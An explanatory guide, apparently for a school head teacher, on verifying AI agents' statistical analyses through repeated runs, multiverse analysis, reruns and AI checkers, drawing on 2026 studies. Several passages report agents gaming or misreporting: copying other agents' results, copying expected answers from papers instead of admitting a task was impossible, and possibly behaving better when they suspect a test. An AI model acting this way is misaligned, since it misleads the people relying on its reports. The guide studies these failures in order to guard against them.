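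Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. The minimum-wage example offers a little evidence about behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the famous study behind the data in 18.7% of its replays. When the researchers disguised the names and dates, this fell to 10.6%, but λ hardly changed, from 1.00 to 1.01. This suggests that the model's restraint there probably didn't depend on knowing the study, although knowing where data come from is different from suspecting a test.

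Li and colleagues warn that a model might behave better because it thinks someone is testing it, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. The first possibility is the bigger worry for the head teacher, because an agent that is careful only with the shuffled copies would pass the test and still search for a flattering result in the real file.

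## What do repeated runs and alternative analyses show?

A user can also keep the data unchanged and see how much the answer depends on the analysis. They can give several fresh agents the same file and request, then compare the answers. They can also have agents list the defensible specifications and run them all, as in the earlier multiverse of eight specifications for the tutoring data. Repeated runs reveal only the choices that agents happen to make, while a multiverse can include other choices if someone thinks of them.

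### The same request ten times

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a task a junior analyst might do. The models had to combine a Canadian province's records of government appointments, work out how often people were reappointed, and fit a regression. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, settings and prompting style ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

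Models often gave different answers when run again with identical settings, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model favour its most probable words. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but the estimated slopes varied in size and direction, and a few runs could have led a reader to report a significant result. The estimates fell into clusters, mainly because of differences in data preparation, such as how models sorted tied records and whether they kept rows with no organisation name.

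Cui and Alexander conclude that repeated independent runs should be standard practice and recommend using models from at least two providers. They tested one task on one dataset, so their results don't show how often other analyses would vary.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose 10% of runs would drop the pupils who left tutoring from the analysis. The chance that none of ten runs drops them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

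| Share of runs that would take the other path | Chance of seeing it in 3 runs | In 10 runs | In 22 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 90% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 36% |
| None, because every run makes the same choice | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, ten runs would cost the school about $17 and 22 runs about $37. Even ten matching answers leave a lot of doubt. If 26% of runs would take a different approach, there is still about a one in 20 chance that none of the ten would take it.

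The last row gives the most serious limit. More runs cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share, such as the repeated boundary error in the Moorfields eye study.

### 150 agents and one market

In a much larger test, described in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market and asked how six features of the market had changed. The agents worked in three stages, which cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, compared with roughly 27 person-years for the human study that inspired the design.

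In trial runs, some agents found other agents' results and copied them, so the researchers had to isolate the agents from one another. A head teacher who repeats an analysis should likewise keep earlier results out of the agent's folder.

The table shows how widely the first-stage estimates varied and which choice explained the most variation.

| What the agents measured | Range of the middle half of estimates, in percentage points a year | Most influential choice | Variance it explained |
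|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Count dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Use logarithms or ordinary values | 88% |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Use logarithms or ordinary values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Type of measure, or whether to ignore plus and minus signs | About 17% |
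| Realised spread (what remains of the gap after prices move) | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Both answers can be correct, because the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls if share prices rise. The agents disagreed about what "volume" meant, and a user could settle that without reading any code.

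On other questions, no single choice explained most of the disagreement, so asking an agent which choice matters most won't always give a complete answer.

The chance of noticing a disagreement also depends on the model. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 agents did. Ten runs drawn from the Codex group would all count shares about 75% of the time, while ten from the Claude group would almost always include both measures. Two Claude models also differed in how they measured market efficiency, with 87% of Sonnet agents choosing a method that no Opus agent chose.

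### Peer review and imitation

In the second stage, two AI reviewers criticised each report and the agents revised their work. Across the six questions, the agents switched to a different measure in 42% of their analyses, but the range of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. The revisions moved estimates away from the middle slightly more often than towards it.

The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure, the range shrank by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for switching.

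In *AI "Errors": Discussion slides*, which discuss a related paper, O'Donovan (2026) notes that the range of the human teams' estimates fell by 47% over four stages of peer review. Some of this convergence may have been imitation too, because Gao and Xiao modelled their stages on the human study, including the one in which analysts see the top-rated reports.

When a user has several conflicting answers, it is therefore a bad idea to show them all to the agents and ask for a consensus. The agents may agree without giving the user any better reason to believe the answer.

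### Do agents vary less than people?

In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared AI agents with the 164 human finance teams. They gave GPT-5.2 the teams' instructions and a description of their data, then ran the code it wrote on the same data file. They conclude that the agents used a narrower set of analysis paths than the human teams and produced less varied estimates.

The evidence that AI agents make a narrower range of analysis choices than human teams is stronger than the evidence that their results vary less. On the market-efficiency question, Huang and colleagues found that every AI run fitted the same type of trend, which only 36% of the human analyses used. No AI run removed or capped extreme values, while about a third of the human analyses did. When the researchers compared estimates on a standard map of these choices, the AI range was narrower on all six questions.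 However, the middle half of the reported estimates covered a narrower range for AI on three questions, an equal range on one and a wider range on two.

O'Donovan also objects to comparing repeated runs of one model with many different people. A fairer human comparison might be one analyst doing the same job on different days. Huang and colleagues tried other OpenAI models and found similar choices, but did not test other companies' models.

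A narrower range of methods is not always worse. Some human teams averaged daily percentage changes in a way that can strongly bias a long-term trend downwards, and the agents avoided this. Huang and colleagues use "AI errors" to mean differences from human practice and take no position on which side is right. But users may never see a sensible alternative, however many times they run the same model. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all fitted a standard trend line, and none used the percentage-change approach that 58% of human teams had used, although the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged that choice.

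### Let agents list the alternatives

Gao and Xiao argue that repeating an analysis wastes effort because the agents keep rediscovering the same choices. They therefore designed an "agentic multiverse analysis", which divides the work so that no agent checks itself:

1. An agent reproduces the published result. A person has already confirmed which result counts as the main one.
2. Another agent lists every analytic choice and its options, without judging them.
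3. A third agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid. It selects the choices likely to matter most and fixes the method for calculating p-values before anyone has run an alternative.
4. A fourth agent writes and runs a program for the chosen specifications, usually between 100 and 250.
5. A fifth agent compares the program with the list and the data, and can block the results until someone fixes an error.
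6. Two more agents check what the original authors wrote about the important choices and produce a report using numbers taken directly from the programs.

The researchers applied this to ten studies from a management journal. Each study cost $28 to $96, with a median of $56, and took the agents two to five hours. The code reviewers found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and the numbers it produced would have looked plausible.

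### Ten published conclusions

Gao and Xiao counted a conclusion as surviving a specification if the effect was in the same direction as published and had a p-value below 0.05. The table shows seven of the ten studies.

| Study | Published direction | Survives | What else the analysis found |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | Two other models doubted that so few units could give an informative p-value |
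| F, main result | 100% | 67% | It survived in every specification that used the authors' preferred form of the treatment variable |
| J | 93% | 47% | In 90 of the 91 surviving specifications, the "effect" also appeared before the treatment |
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect was about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | The original p-value treated related observations as too independent |
| H | 77% | 0% | A test based on the study's random assignment found no significant effect |
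| E | 22% | 0% | Most specifications pointed the other way |

Study C treated related observations as separate tests, an error that could easily occur in education. For example, if whole schools receive tutoring, counting each pupil as a separate test of it makes the result look too certain. Correcting the error left the direction of C's effect almost unchanged but removed most of its statistical significance.

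Study J shows why survival should not be treated as a score. Its 47% was one of the better results, but its effect appeared before the treatment and so probably has another cause. A head teacher who saw only the percentages would rank J above A, although A passed its equivalent checks.

The agents also tested claims that readers normally have to take on trust. In five of the ten papers, the data did not support an explicit claim about an analytical choice or check. One paper said that leaving out some of the treated groups gave similar results, but when the agents left them out, the effect fell to almost zero.

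A second company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the whole procedure and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements came from the method for calculating p-values. In the fourth, Sol never proposed an adjustment for existing trends that the first analysis had included everywhere, and its survival rate was 46%, compared with 10% in the first analysis. A missing option can therefore make a result look much more robust, so Gao and Xiao recommend combining the lists of options from several models.

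### What happened with 324 papers

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) then applied a similar procedure to 324 finance and accounting papers, with 62,409 specifications in all. For papers that reported an effect, an average of 68% of specifications kept the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10.

Some of the fragility suggested by the 25% average may come from different data rather than different analytical choices. The agents found the original authors' data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild most datasets from newer versions of the sources. For papers that reported an effect, they reproduced 42% of the main estimates. When they reproduced the main estimate, the average share of supporting specifications was 41%, compared with 14% when they did not.

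Gao and Xiao also warn against expecting a credible result to hold in every alternative analysis, because a real effect can lose significance when an alternative adds noise. But in 16% of the papers that reported an effect, changing a single choice took the claim from holding in at least half the specifications to holding in no more than a tenth. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome. A head teacher is well placed to judge that definition, such as whether "progress" should mean a test score or a teacher's assessment.

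### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues define the m-value, short for "multiverse value", as the probability that an acceptable analysis path would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. It compares the reported result with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with results from the same analysis on hypothetical new data.

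A two-sided m-value is estimated as twice the smaller of two shares, the share of specifications with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it. Only one of the school's eight specifications gives an effect of at least +2.7, so the m-value of that result is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. Eight specifications are too few for fine distinctions. The most extreme result could have an m-value of 0.05 only if there were at least 40 specifications.

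Miao and colleagues collect the alternatives through a process they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers who favour one answer, favour the opposite answer or have no stated belief.
2. Several agents work from each description, and the system records every specification they try, not just the one they would report.
3. Another AI reviews the specifications and removes those with major errors in their methods.
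4. The researchers compare the reported result with the ones that remain.

For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after checks. This cost about $100. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than sampling error did.

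The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been typical draws from the agents' collection, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human teams' analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But human analysts may also have used good methods that the agents didn't try. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of model that was missing from the agents' collection. A low m-value is a reason to ask why an analysis differs from the others, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose the analysis for its result. Rebuilding the collection with Codex gave similar m-values, so the result depends less on one company's model. Both companies' agents could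 still have missed the same alternative analyses.

Bad specifications can also distort the comparison. Suppose agents produce 100 analyses of the school's data, and 98 wrongly drop the leavers and report about +3. The other two are correct and report +1, which gets an m-value of 2 × 2/100 = 0.04. The correct answer looks suspicious because the wrong one is so common, so bad specifications have to be screened out before the m-value is calculated.

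### Choices that the report leaves out

Lists made in advance can miss choices that agents make in their code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the decisions from each finished analysis's program and report, groups equivalent ones and shows where the analyses differ.

The tool identified 317 points at which analyses could differ, based on 204 agent analyses from the football experiment by Bertran and colleagues and 19 from the original human teams. Only 17 of these points were common (reached by at least a quarter of the analyses) and also seriously divided the analyses. The total is uncertain, since repeating one stage on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 points, but the common points were stable.

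Around 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the accompanying text. Changing the model that reads the code roughly doubled this estimate in one comparison. Processing the collection cost $804. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested whether the tool helps users.

The tool shows which choices affect the results but hides whether each option raises or lowers them, so that users judge the options on their merits. A head teacher could easily copy this feature by asking a fresh agent to compare the programs from ten runs and list the differences in plain language, without giving any estimates. They can then decide which options fit the question before seeing how each one changes the estimated effect.

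### Choosing the run with the best answer

Repeated runs also make it easier to cheat, sometimes without intending to. If one run in ten would give the answer the school hopes for, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing it at least once. Readers can see that the runs disagree if the head teacher reports all ten, but not if the head teacher reports only the favourite.

The school should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, along with a rule for handling differences between their results. The report should give every result, including failed runs, and explain why the school rejected any of them. The school should reject a result because of an error in the analysis only if it would reject a result it liked for the same error.

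### Reading ten answers about tutoring

Suppose ten fresh agents answer the school's neutral request, and the head teacher also asks each one for the number of pupils and the main choices it made.

| Runs | Tutored pupils included | Starting scores | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | Not adjusted | +1.0 |
| 3 | 100 | Adjusted | +2.3 |
| 1 | 80 | Not adjusted | +3.0 |

The head teacher can reject the +3.0, because the question was about everyone who drew a place. The other two answers are both defensible. As with the specifications in a multiverse, the 6–3 split is not a vote, because it depends on how often each method happened to appear. An average would have the same problem.

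Under the school's written plan, +1.0 remains the main result, but the governors should also hear about the +2.3. If there were no plan, the report should give both results and say that the decision depends on the adjustment. The head teacher could then ask a statistician about that one choice, which is a much smaller job than reviewing the whole analysis.

Matching results are more trustworthy when the runs use models from different companies and the alternative analyses include options that no run chose by default. They still need to be checked against the data, because all ten agents could have left out the same 20 pupils.

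## What does it prove when someone else repeats the work?

The head teacher can also ask a colleague, a statistician or another agent to repeat the analysis. What a matching answer proves depends on what they repeated. They might rerun the original code on the original data, or write new code from the same plan, which is often called recoding. Or an expert might read the analysis and judge the choices behind it, perhaps without running anything.

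The agent that dropped the 20 leavers reported +3. A colleague who reruns its program also gets +3, because the program drops the leavers again. A second programmer who has only the spreadsheet and the written plan keeps all 100 pupils and gets +1, and the two then have to find out why their results differ. A statistician reading the report will probably object if it describes comparing only finishers with untutored pupils, but will see nothing to object to if it describes the tutored group as "all tutored pupils".

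| Failure | Rerunning the code | New code from the plan | Expert review of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Rarely | Often, unless both programmers make the same mistake | Only if the expert reads the code or inspects the data |
| Indefensible choice | No | No, if the plan contains it | Often |
| Defensible choice that decides the answer | No | Only if the plan leaves it open and the programmers choose differently | Yes, but someone has to run the alternative to see its effect |
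| Undisclosed change | Only if it happened outside the code | Yes, if the plan settles the point | Only by comparing the plan with the code or log |
| Report misstates the work | Wrong numbers, but not wrong wording | Wrong numbers, but not wrong wording | Yes, if the expert also sees the results |

The agent may change the data outside its code, for example by deleting the 20 rows from the spreadsheet before running its program. A colleague who runs that program on the school's original file will get +1 and discover the deletion. If the colleague uses the agent's shortened file, the answer will be +3 again. Whoever repeats the work should therefore start from the original file.

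### Why reruns fail

Most of the evidence on reruns comes from audits of published research. For *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2023), Fišar, Greiner and colleagues recruited more than 700 reviewers to repeat the analyses in nearly 500 articles from one journal. Since 2019, the journal has required authors to supply their data and code, with exceptions for confidential or licensed data.

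Reviewers fully or largely reproduced 95% of the articles under this policy for which they had the data and could run the software, and 68% of all articles under the policy. The table shows why the other 136 articles failed, some for more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The reviewer could not get the data | 88% |
| Code was missing | 13% |
| The documentation was inadequate | 7% |
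| The code stopped with an error that the reviewer could not fix | 5% |
| The results were partly different | 4% |
| The software or hardware requirements were too demanding | 3% |

Only about six of the 136 articles failed because the reviewer got different results. A failed rerun therefore usually means that something is missing, and is weak evidence about whether the original answer was right.

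The verdict also depends a little on who does the rerun. When two reviewers repeated the analysis in the same article, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was at least largely reproducible. When they disagreed, the project used the more favourable verdict, reasoning that a reviewer is unlikely to arrive at the published numbers by accident.

A school may be unable to let pupils' records leave the building. Some contributors to the journal had the same problem and supplied complete logs instead, so reviewers could at least compare the article with the recorded output. The comparison can reveal a copying mistake, but the reviewer has to trust that the log came from the real data.

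### The more a checker has to rebuild, the less often the numbers match

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, started with a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. Data were available for only 24% of them. The project tested 145 papers, including some for which analysts had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

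| What the analysts had | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 75% | 88% |
| Data only, so they wrote new code | 43% | 73% |
| Original sources only, so they rebuilt the data and wrote new code | 11% | 38% |

"Approximately" means within 15% of the published figures, or within 0.05 for p-values. The percentages in the table come from the accepted manuscript. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of the published version, gives slightly higher figures for the first row, 77% and 91%.

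The analysts who wrote new code often had to guess what the original authors had done, and sometimes made mistakes themselves. The papers in the three rows also differ, and authors who share their code may be more careful in general. The results therefore don't show that new code exposes mistakes in more than half of all papers. Recoding can find errors that a rerun can't, but it also produces more false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one.

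### Exact numbers from faulty code

A rerun can repeat a mistake. The best evidence for this is *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of researchers re-examined 110 recent articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. About 85% were computationally reproducible, but the teams found coding errors in about 25%. Even if every article that failed to reproduce had contained an error, roughly one article in ten must have been reproducible despite errors in its code.

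Not all of these errors affected the conclusions, but some were serious. Some datasets contained many duplicated records. In other cases, the authors had mislabelled who received the treatment or had used a different model from the one in the article. Rerunning the code would not have revealed these problems. The teams could read the code and compare it with the article. They spent an average of 13 working days on each project, including time for testing alternative analyses.

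Some teams rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. They found major differences in three of 23 attempts and minor differences in ten. This is a high rate, but the teams chose what to recode, and different software can give slightly different answers even when nobody has made a mistake.

The true share of articles with errors is probably above 25%. Nearly all the authors supplied cleaned data, but only about 30% also supplied the raw data and the code that cleaned it, so nobody could check the cleaning in the other cases. A colleague has the same problem if the head teacher gives them a file from which the agent has already removed the leavers.

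### Agents can do the rerunning

Rerunning someone else's code is tedious, and agents have become good at it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) describes SocSci-Repro-Bench, a test with 221 tasks based on 54 published papers. One task, for example, might be to find a particular coefficient by running a paper's code. The researchers first ran the code by hand three times to check that it gave the same results. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing, and the agent had to say so to be marked correct.

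| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks on which the agent produced no answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised when the agent also had the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Newer models have replaced both of these. Codex often gave up when the code referred to folders on the authors' computers or needed software that was not installed, while Claude Code fixed these problems every time. A user would notice an agent giving up, so wrong answers are more worrying, and about a quarter of the tasks that Codex completed had one.

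### Keep the expected answer away from the checker

The last row of the table matters most to someone who wants an independent check. Having the published paper helped both agents slightly on the test as a whole, probably because it explained how the files fitted together. But on the impossible tasks, they sometimes copied the number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not calculate it. Claude Code's 63.3% means that it failed to report the problem in 11 of 30 attempts (three runs of ten tasks). Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, but a drop from 30 out of 30 to 19 is large enough to take seriously.

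The researchers then gave the agents the paper and told them to select results that matched it closely. Claude Code recognized 70% of the impossible tasks and Codex recognized 60%. Claude Code did no worse than when it had the paper without that instruction, so seeing the answer seems to have caused its drop in recognition.

Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on 28 sets of social science materials from an older test, CORE-Bench, when they could see the papers' titles and authors. After the researchers removed those details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents may have used the titles and authors to recall or look up some of the answers.

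A checker should therefore commit to a number before seeing the reported one. The head teacher can supply the original spreadsheet and the plan, plus the program if the job is a rerun, but should hold back the report and any saved results or charts. Comments in the program can also reveal the answer. Once the checker has written down its result, the head teacher can compare it with the reported one.

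It may also help to ask the checker for one figure that the file cannot provide, such as the effect of tutoring on homework when no column records homework. If the checker returns a number anyway, it has failed. Nobody has tested whether this protects ordinary users, but it copies the part of SocSci-Repro-Bench that exposed the problem.

### How closely should new code match?

Alizadeh and colleagues also asked, in their experiment on immigration and social policy, how much information an agent needs to recover published results. The agents tried to reproduce 72 coefficients from the original study with five levels of access, from the research question alone to all the materials.

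With the original code, Claude Code and Codex both matched the published numbers. Without it, Claude Code matched the coefficient, its z-score (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) and its significance marker less than 1% of the time on average. Codex averaged 1.1% when it had only a description of the methods, and 39.4% when it was also given the statistical model and the published results. The 39.4% is an average over five runs that varied widely. Two matched at least 95.8% of the numbers and others matched almost none, perhaps because only some runs used the same estimation routine and rounding as the original analysis.

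The agents did much better on the broader findings. Given only the methods, Claude Code got both the direction and the statistical significance right for 69% of the coefficients, and Codex for 78%. Once they knew the model, both got more than 91% right.

Much of the remaining mismatch came from the four choices that the original article didn't explain: how to handle the "no answer" code for income, how to classify people outside the labour force, how to group levels of education, and which country to use as the baseline. The article's code showed what had been chosen in each case.

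The reruns also revealed a mistake in the published article. One coefficient had two asterisks, but its z-score of 2.458 warranted only one under the table's key. Reruns are good at catching this kind of error, in which a correct calculation is reported incorrectly.

The head teacher can expect a closer match, because the tutoring plan only involves subtracting one average from another. Two correct programs should give exactly +1. With a complex model, small differences in the decimals are normal, but a different number of pupils or a reversed effect needs an explanation.

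### What 420 failures had in common

Agents can also write the analysis code when they have the data and the published paper. Liu and colleagues split the 20 cancer studies into 2,190 claims, and their agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 77.4% of them. A number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published figure. Another 3.5% of the claims were close, and 420 (19.2%) failed.

| Cause of failure | Claims |
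|---|---|
| The data were unavailable | 212 |
| The data seemed to have changed since publication | 39 |
| The agent made an error | 48 |
| The paper did not describe the analysis fully enough | 47 |
| The agent had to approximate software it did not have | 28 |
| The researchers suspected a mistake in their own extraction or grading of the claim | 20 |
| Unknown | 26 |

More than half of the agent's 48 errors were departures from the published method or comparison, and another 13 involved the wrong group of patients. The original agent might make the same kinds of mistake. When two programs disagree, the user has no reason to assume the newer one is right.

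Most of the other causes are easier to prevent at a school than in cancer research. The head teacher has the file, can make a dated copy before the agent uses it, and can fill gaps in the plan by answering questions.

### What an expert adds

Neither rerunning nor recoding shows whether the plan was sensible. For that, the user needs someone who understands the method and the subject.

Liu and colleagues had AI systems try alternative analyses of the 579 findings that their agent had fully reproduced. The systems suggested that a different choice could seriously affect 55 of them. A coauthor with medical expertise then examined ten of these cases and concluded that a defensible alternative did not overturn the finding in nine of them. The tenth needed more work.

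In one of the nine, the original study had found no significant improvement in survival from bone sarcoma, a type of cancer, in the 2000s or 2010s. An AI system selected patients using a different set of codes, which added 3,974 records, and the improvement became significant. The expert checked the database and its manuals and judged that the new codes had changed which disease the study was about. A programmer could have run both versions correctly without noticing the change.

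One expert's opinion on ten cases is limited evidence, and the expert belonged to the research team. Experience does seem to help. In the project by Brodeur and colleagues, teams with more experience found that fewer results held up under alternative analyses, perhaps because they were better at spotting weak points. But expertise is not enough if the expert sees only a summary, as when trained reviewers approved reports with opposite conclusions in Miao and colleagues' experiment.

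An expert is therefore most useful when asked a specific question. Someone asked "Is this report all right?" is likely to skim it and approve. A statistician can answer "Should pupils who stopped attending count as tutored if we are deciding whether to offer places next year?" in a few minutes, without opening the code.

### An automatic rerun in a web browser

*Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (Lakens, 2026) describes a free tool that checks a research paper without needing AI. It reruns the paper's code, searches the output for every reported result, and looks for missing files, changed file names and numbers that the code never calculates.

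Lakens demonstrates it on two versions of a small classroom experiment. In the good version, the code calculates every number and inserts it into the text. The bad version contains deliberate mistakes: the results were typed by hand, a value was removed from the analysis without mention, the text reports results that the code does not produce, and an error stops the code before the last analysis.

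The removed value is still in the shared data, so rerunning the code on it should give different results. If the code itself had removed the value, the numbers would have matched. A tool like this could therefore catch an agent that deletes the leavers by hand, but not one that deletes them in its program.

A non-programmer can upload a paper or a folder to Metacheck's website. For pupils' data, it is safer to run the tool on the school's own computer, which requires installing a program called Docker. An unknown script can also read or delete files, so the more protected setup runs the code in a closed environment with no internet connection. Lakens designed the tool for research papers, so there may be little it can check in a short report to governors.

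An agent's code may not be enough for someone to repeat what it did. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 AI research systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% with seeds or execution traces. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and without it a rerun may give slightly different results. An execution trace, much like an execution log, is a record of what the program did as it ran.

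These percentages describe what developers published, not what a user can get by asking, and they come from a small sample, mostly of systems for AI research. They still show why the head teacher should request the log along with the program. The final program contains only one analysis, so a colleague who reruns it will not learn that the agent tried 50 others.

### How institutions protect people who cannot read the code

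Drug companies routinely make decisions based on analyses that their executives could not check themselves. For important results in clinical trials, many use independent double programming:

1. A statistician writes a detailed specification of the analysis.
2. Two programmers write code from it without looking at each other's work.
3. A computer compares their results value by value.
4. The programmers trace each difference to its cause and correct the code, or the specification if it was unclear.

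Having a second programmer repeat the work can catch a mistake such as the boundary error in the Moorfields study. It will not catch an error in the specification, because both programmers will implement it. It also doesn't help much if they tend to make the same mistakes. Separate runs in the Moorfields study repeated the boundary error, so running the same model twice is a poor substitute for using two programmers.

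The recoding attempts by Brodeur and colleagues give some idea of what a second program can reveal. But the original studies had not used double programming, so the attempts don't measure how many errors it prevents in a drug trial.

Researchers can also ask a third party for a reproducibility certificate. Cascad, a certification service founded by French academics, reruns a study's code on its data and certifies how closely the output matches the paper. Some journals do similar checks themselves. According to Fišar and colleagues, the American Economic Association pays a data editor, whose team fully reproduces the results before the association's journals accept a paper. A certificate confirms that the numbers came from the study's code and data, but the analysis could still be wrong.

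Evidence on whether these checks improve published work is weak. Miske and colleagues exactly reproduced 65% of the papers they tested from journals that checked reproducibility, compared with 40% from journals with no relevant policy. But the rate was 72% for journals that only required authors to share data and code. Only two of the 62 journals were carrying out checks in 2018, the last year of the sample, and reproducibility may differ between fields for reasons other than journal policy.

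In 2012, the British government had to cancel a competition to run a major railway line after finding serious flaws in its own analysis. The Treasury later published the Aqua Book, a guide to producing reliable analysis for government. The Aqua Book divides responsibility among three roles. The commissioner, who needs the answer, has to make the question and its purpose clear. The analyst does the work. An assurer who did not do the analysis then confirms to the commissioner that someone has checked it adequately. The amount of checking should be proportionate to the stakes.

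The Aqua Book is guidance, not an experiment, so it gives no figure for how many errors this arrangement catches. But its description of the commissioner suits a non-programmer well. As commissioner, the head teacher is responsible for explaining what the school needs to decide, what −99 means and how large an effect would justify the cost. A colleague comfortable with spreadsheets could act as assurer by confirming that the checks took place and that somebody resolved the differences.

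### What one school can afford

A rerun is the quickest option. The median reviewer in the Management Science project spent four hours on an article, but rerunning a saved program for 200 pupils should take minutes. The main reason to do it is to confirm that the reported numbers come from the program and the original file.

Paying a person to recode the analysis could cost more than the question is worth. A fresh agent, preferably from another company, can do it for a few dollars. It should receive the original spreadsheet and the plan, but not the first agent's code or answer. This is different from asking an AI reviewer to search the first agent's work for errors.

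Suppose the first agent reports 80 pupils with a place and an effect of +3, while the second reports 100 and +1. The head teacher should check the number of pupils first, because the plan already lists it as 100. If the counts match but the effects still differ, each agent can list its steps in plain language, and the head teacher can look for the first step that differs.

If both agents report 100 pupils, 98 pupils and an effect of +1, a coding error is much less likely. The school still doesn't know whether the plan was right to rule out adjusting for starting scores. That is a question for a statistician, preferably before either agent starts the analysis. Formal certification and professional double programming make more sense when the same analysis will guide spending across hundreds of schools.

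## Can a second AI do the checking?

The head teacher can give a second agent the finished analysis and ask it to look for mistakes, instead of asking it to redo the work. Such a checker is useful if it finds most of the real errors (high recall) and most of its objections are right (high precision). Researchers have measured recall much more often than precision.

### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

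In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on policy evaluation, economics that estimates what a law, tax or subsidy achieved. Their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, and paying skilled people to review them all was too expensive.

Researchers wrote a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which defines the types of error a checker should catch. They then measured the share of known errors that each of 80 checkers detected.

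A test like this needs papers whose errors the researchers already know. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes one way to make them:

1. A program lists places in a sound paper where an error could go, such as an equation or a paragraph about an experiment.
2. An AI model picks some of these places, rewrites each passage so that it is wrong, and records why.
3. Further checks remove changes that are not genuine errors, and people inspect a sample of the rest.
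4. The checker comments on the altered paper, and the researchers count how many of the planted errors it identifies.

The best results on CRED improved very quickly.

| Date | Recall of the best checkers |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 30% |
| February 2026 | About 83% (one error in six missed) |
| July 2026 | 99% (Codex 5.6 Sol) |

Checking also became much cheaper. The lowest price of a checker that finds half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

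The 99% applies only to papers with one planted error. The share of errors found falls when a paper contains several, and bad analyses often have more than one. If an agent drops the 20 leavers and also reads the two −99s as gains, a checker may report the first mistake and miss the second, so it makes sense to run a new check after correcting an error.

There is also no matching figure for false alarms to go with the 99%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether a checker's objections were valid, but that checker used Codex 5.5, the leading model when they chose it. A different model later reached 99%.

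Finally, the checkers' confidence scores were poorly calibrated. If the scores were well calibrated, about 90% of the judgments made with 90% confidence would be right, and the head teacher could call a statistician only when the checker was unsure. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too unreliable to show when human review is unnecessary.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten papers, acknowledges that nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers, so AI systems could be worst at the most common and important kinds. All the systems it tested struggled with omissions, as human readers do. A report that never mentions the 20 leavers contains this kind of error.

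The choice of checker also matters a lot. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three of the better systems, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, found 57% to 73% of subtle planted errors. Two open-weight models trained to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all planted errors, even in that field.

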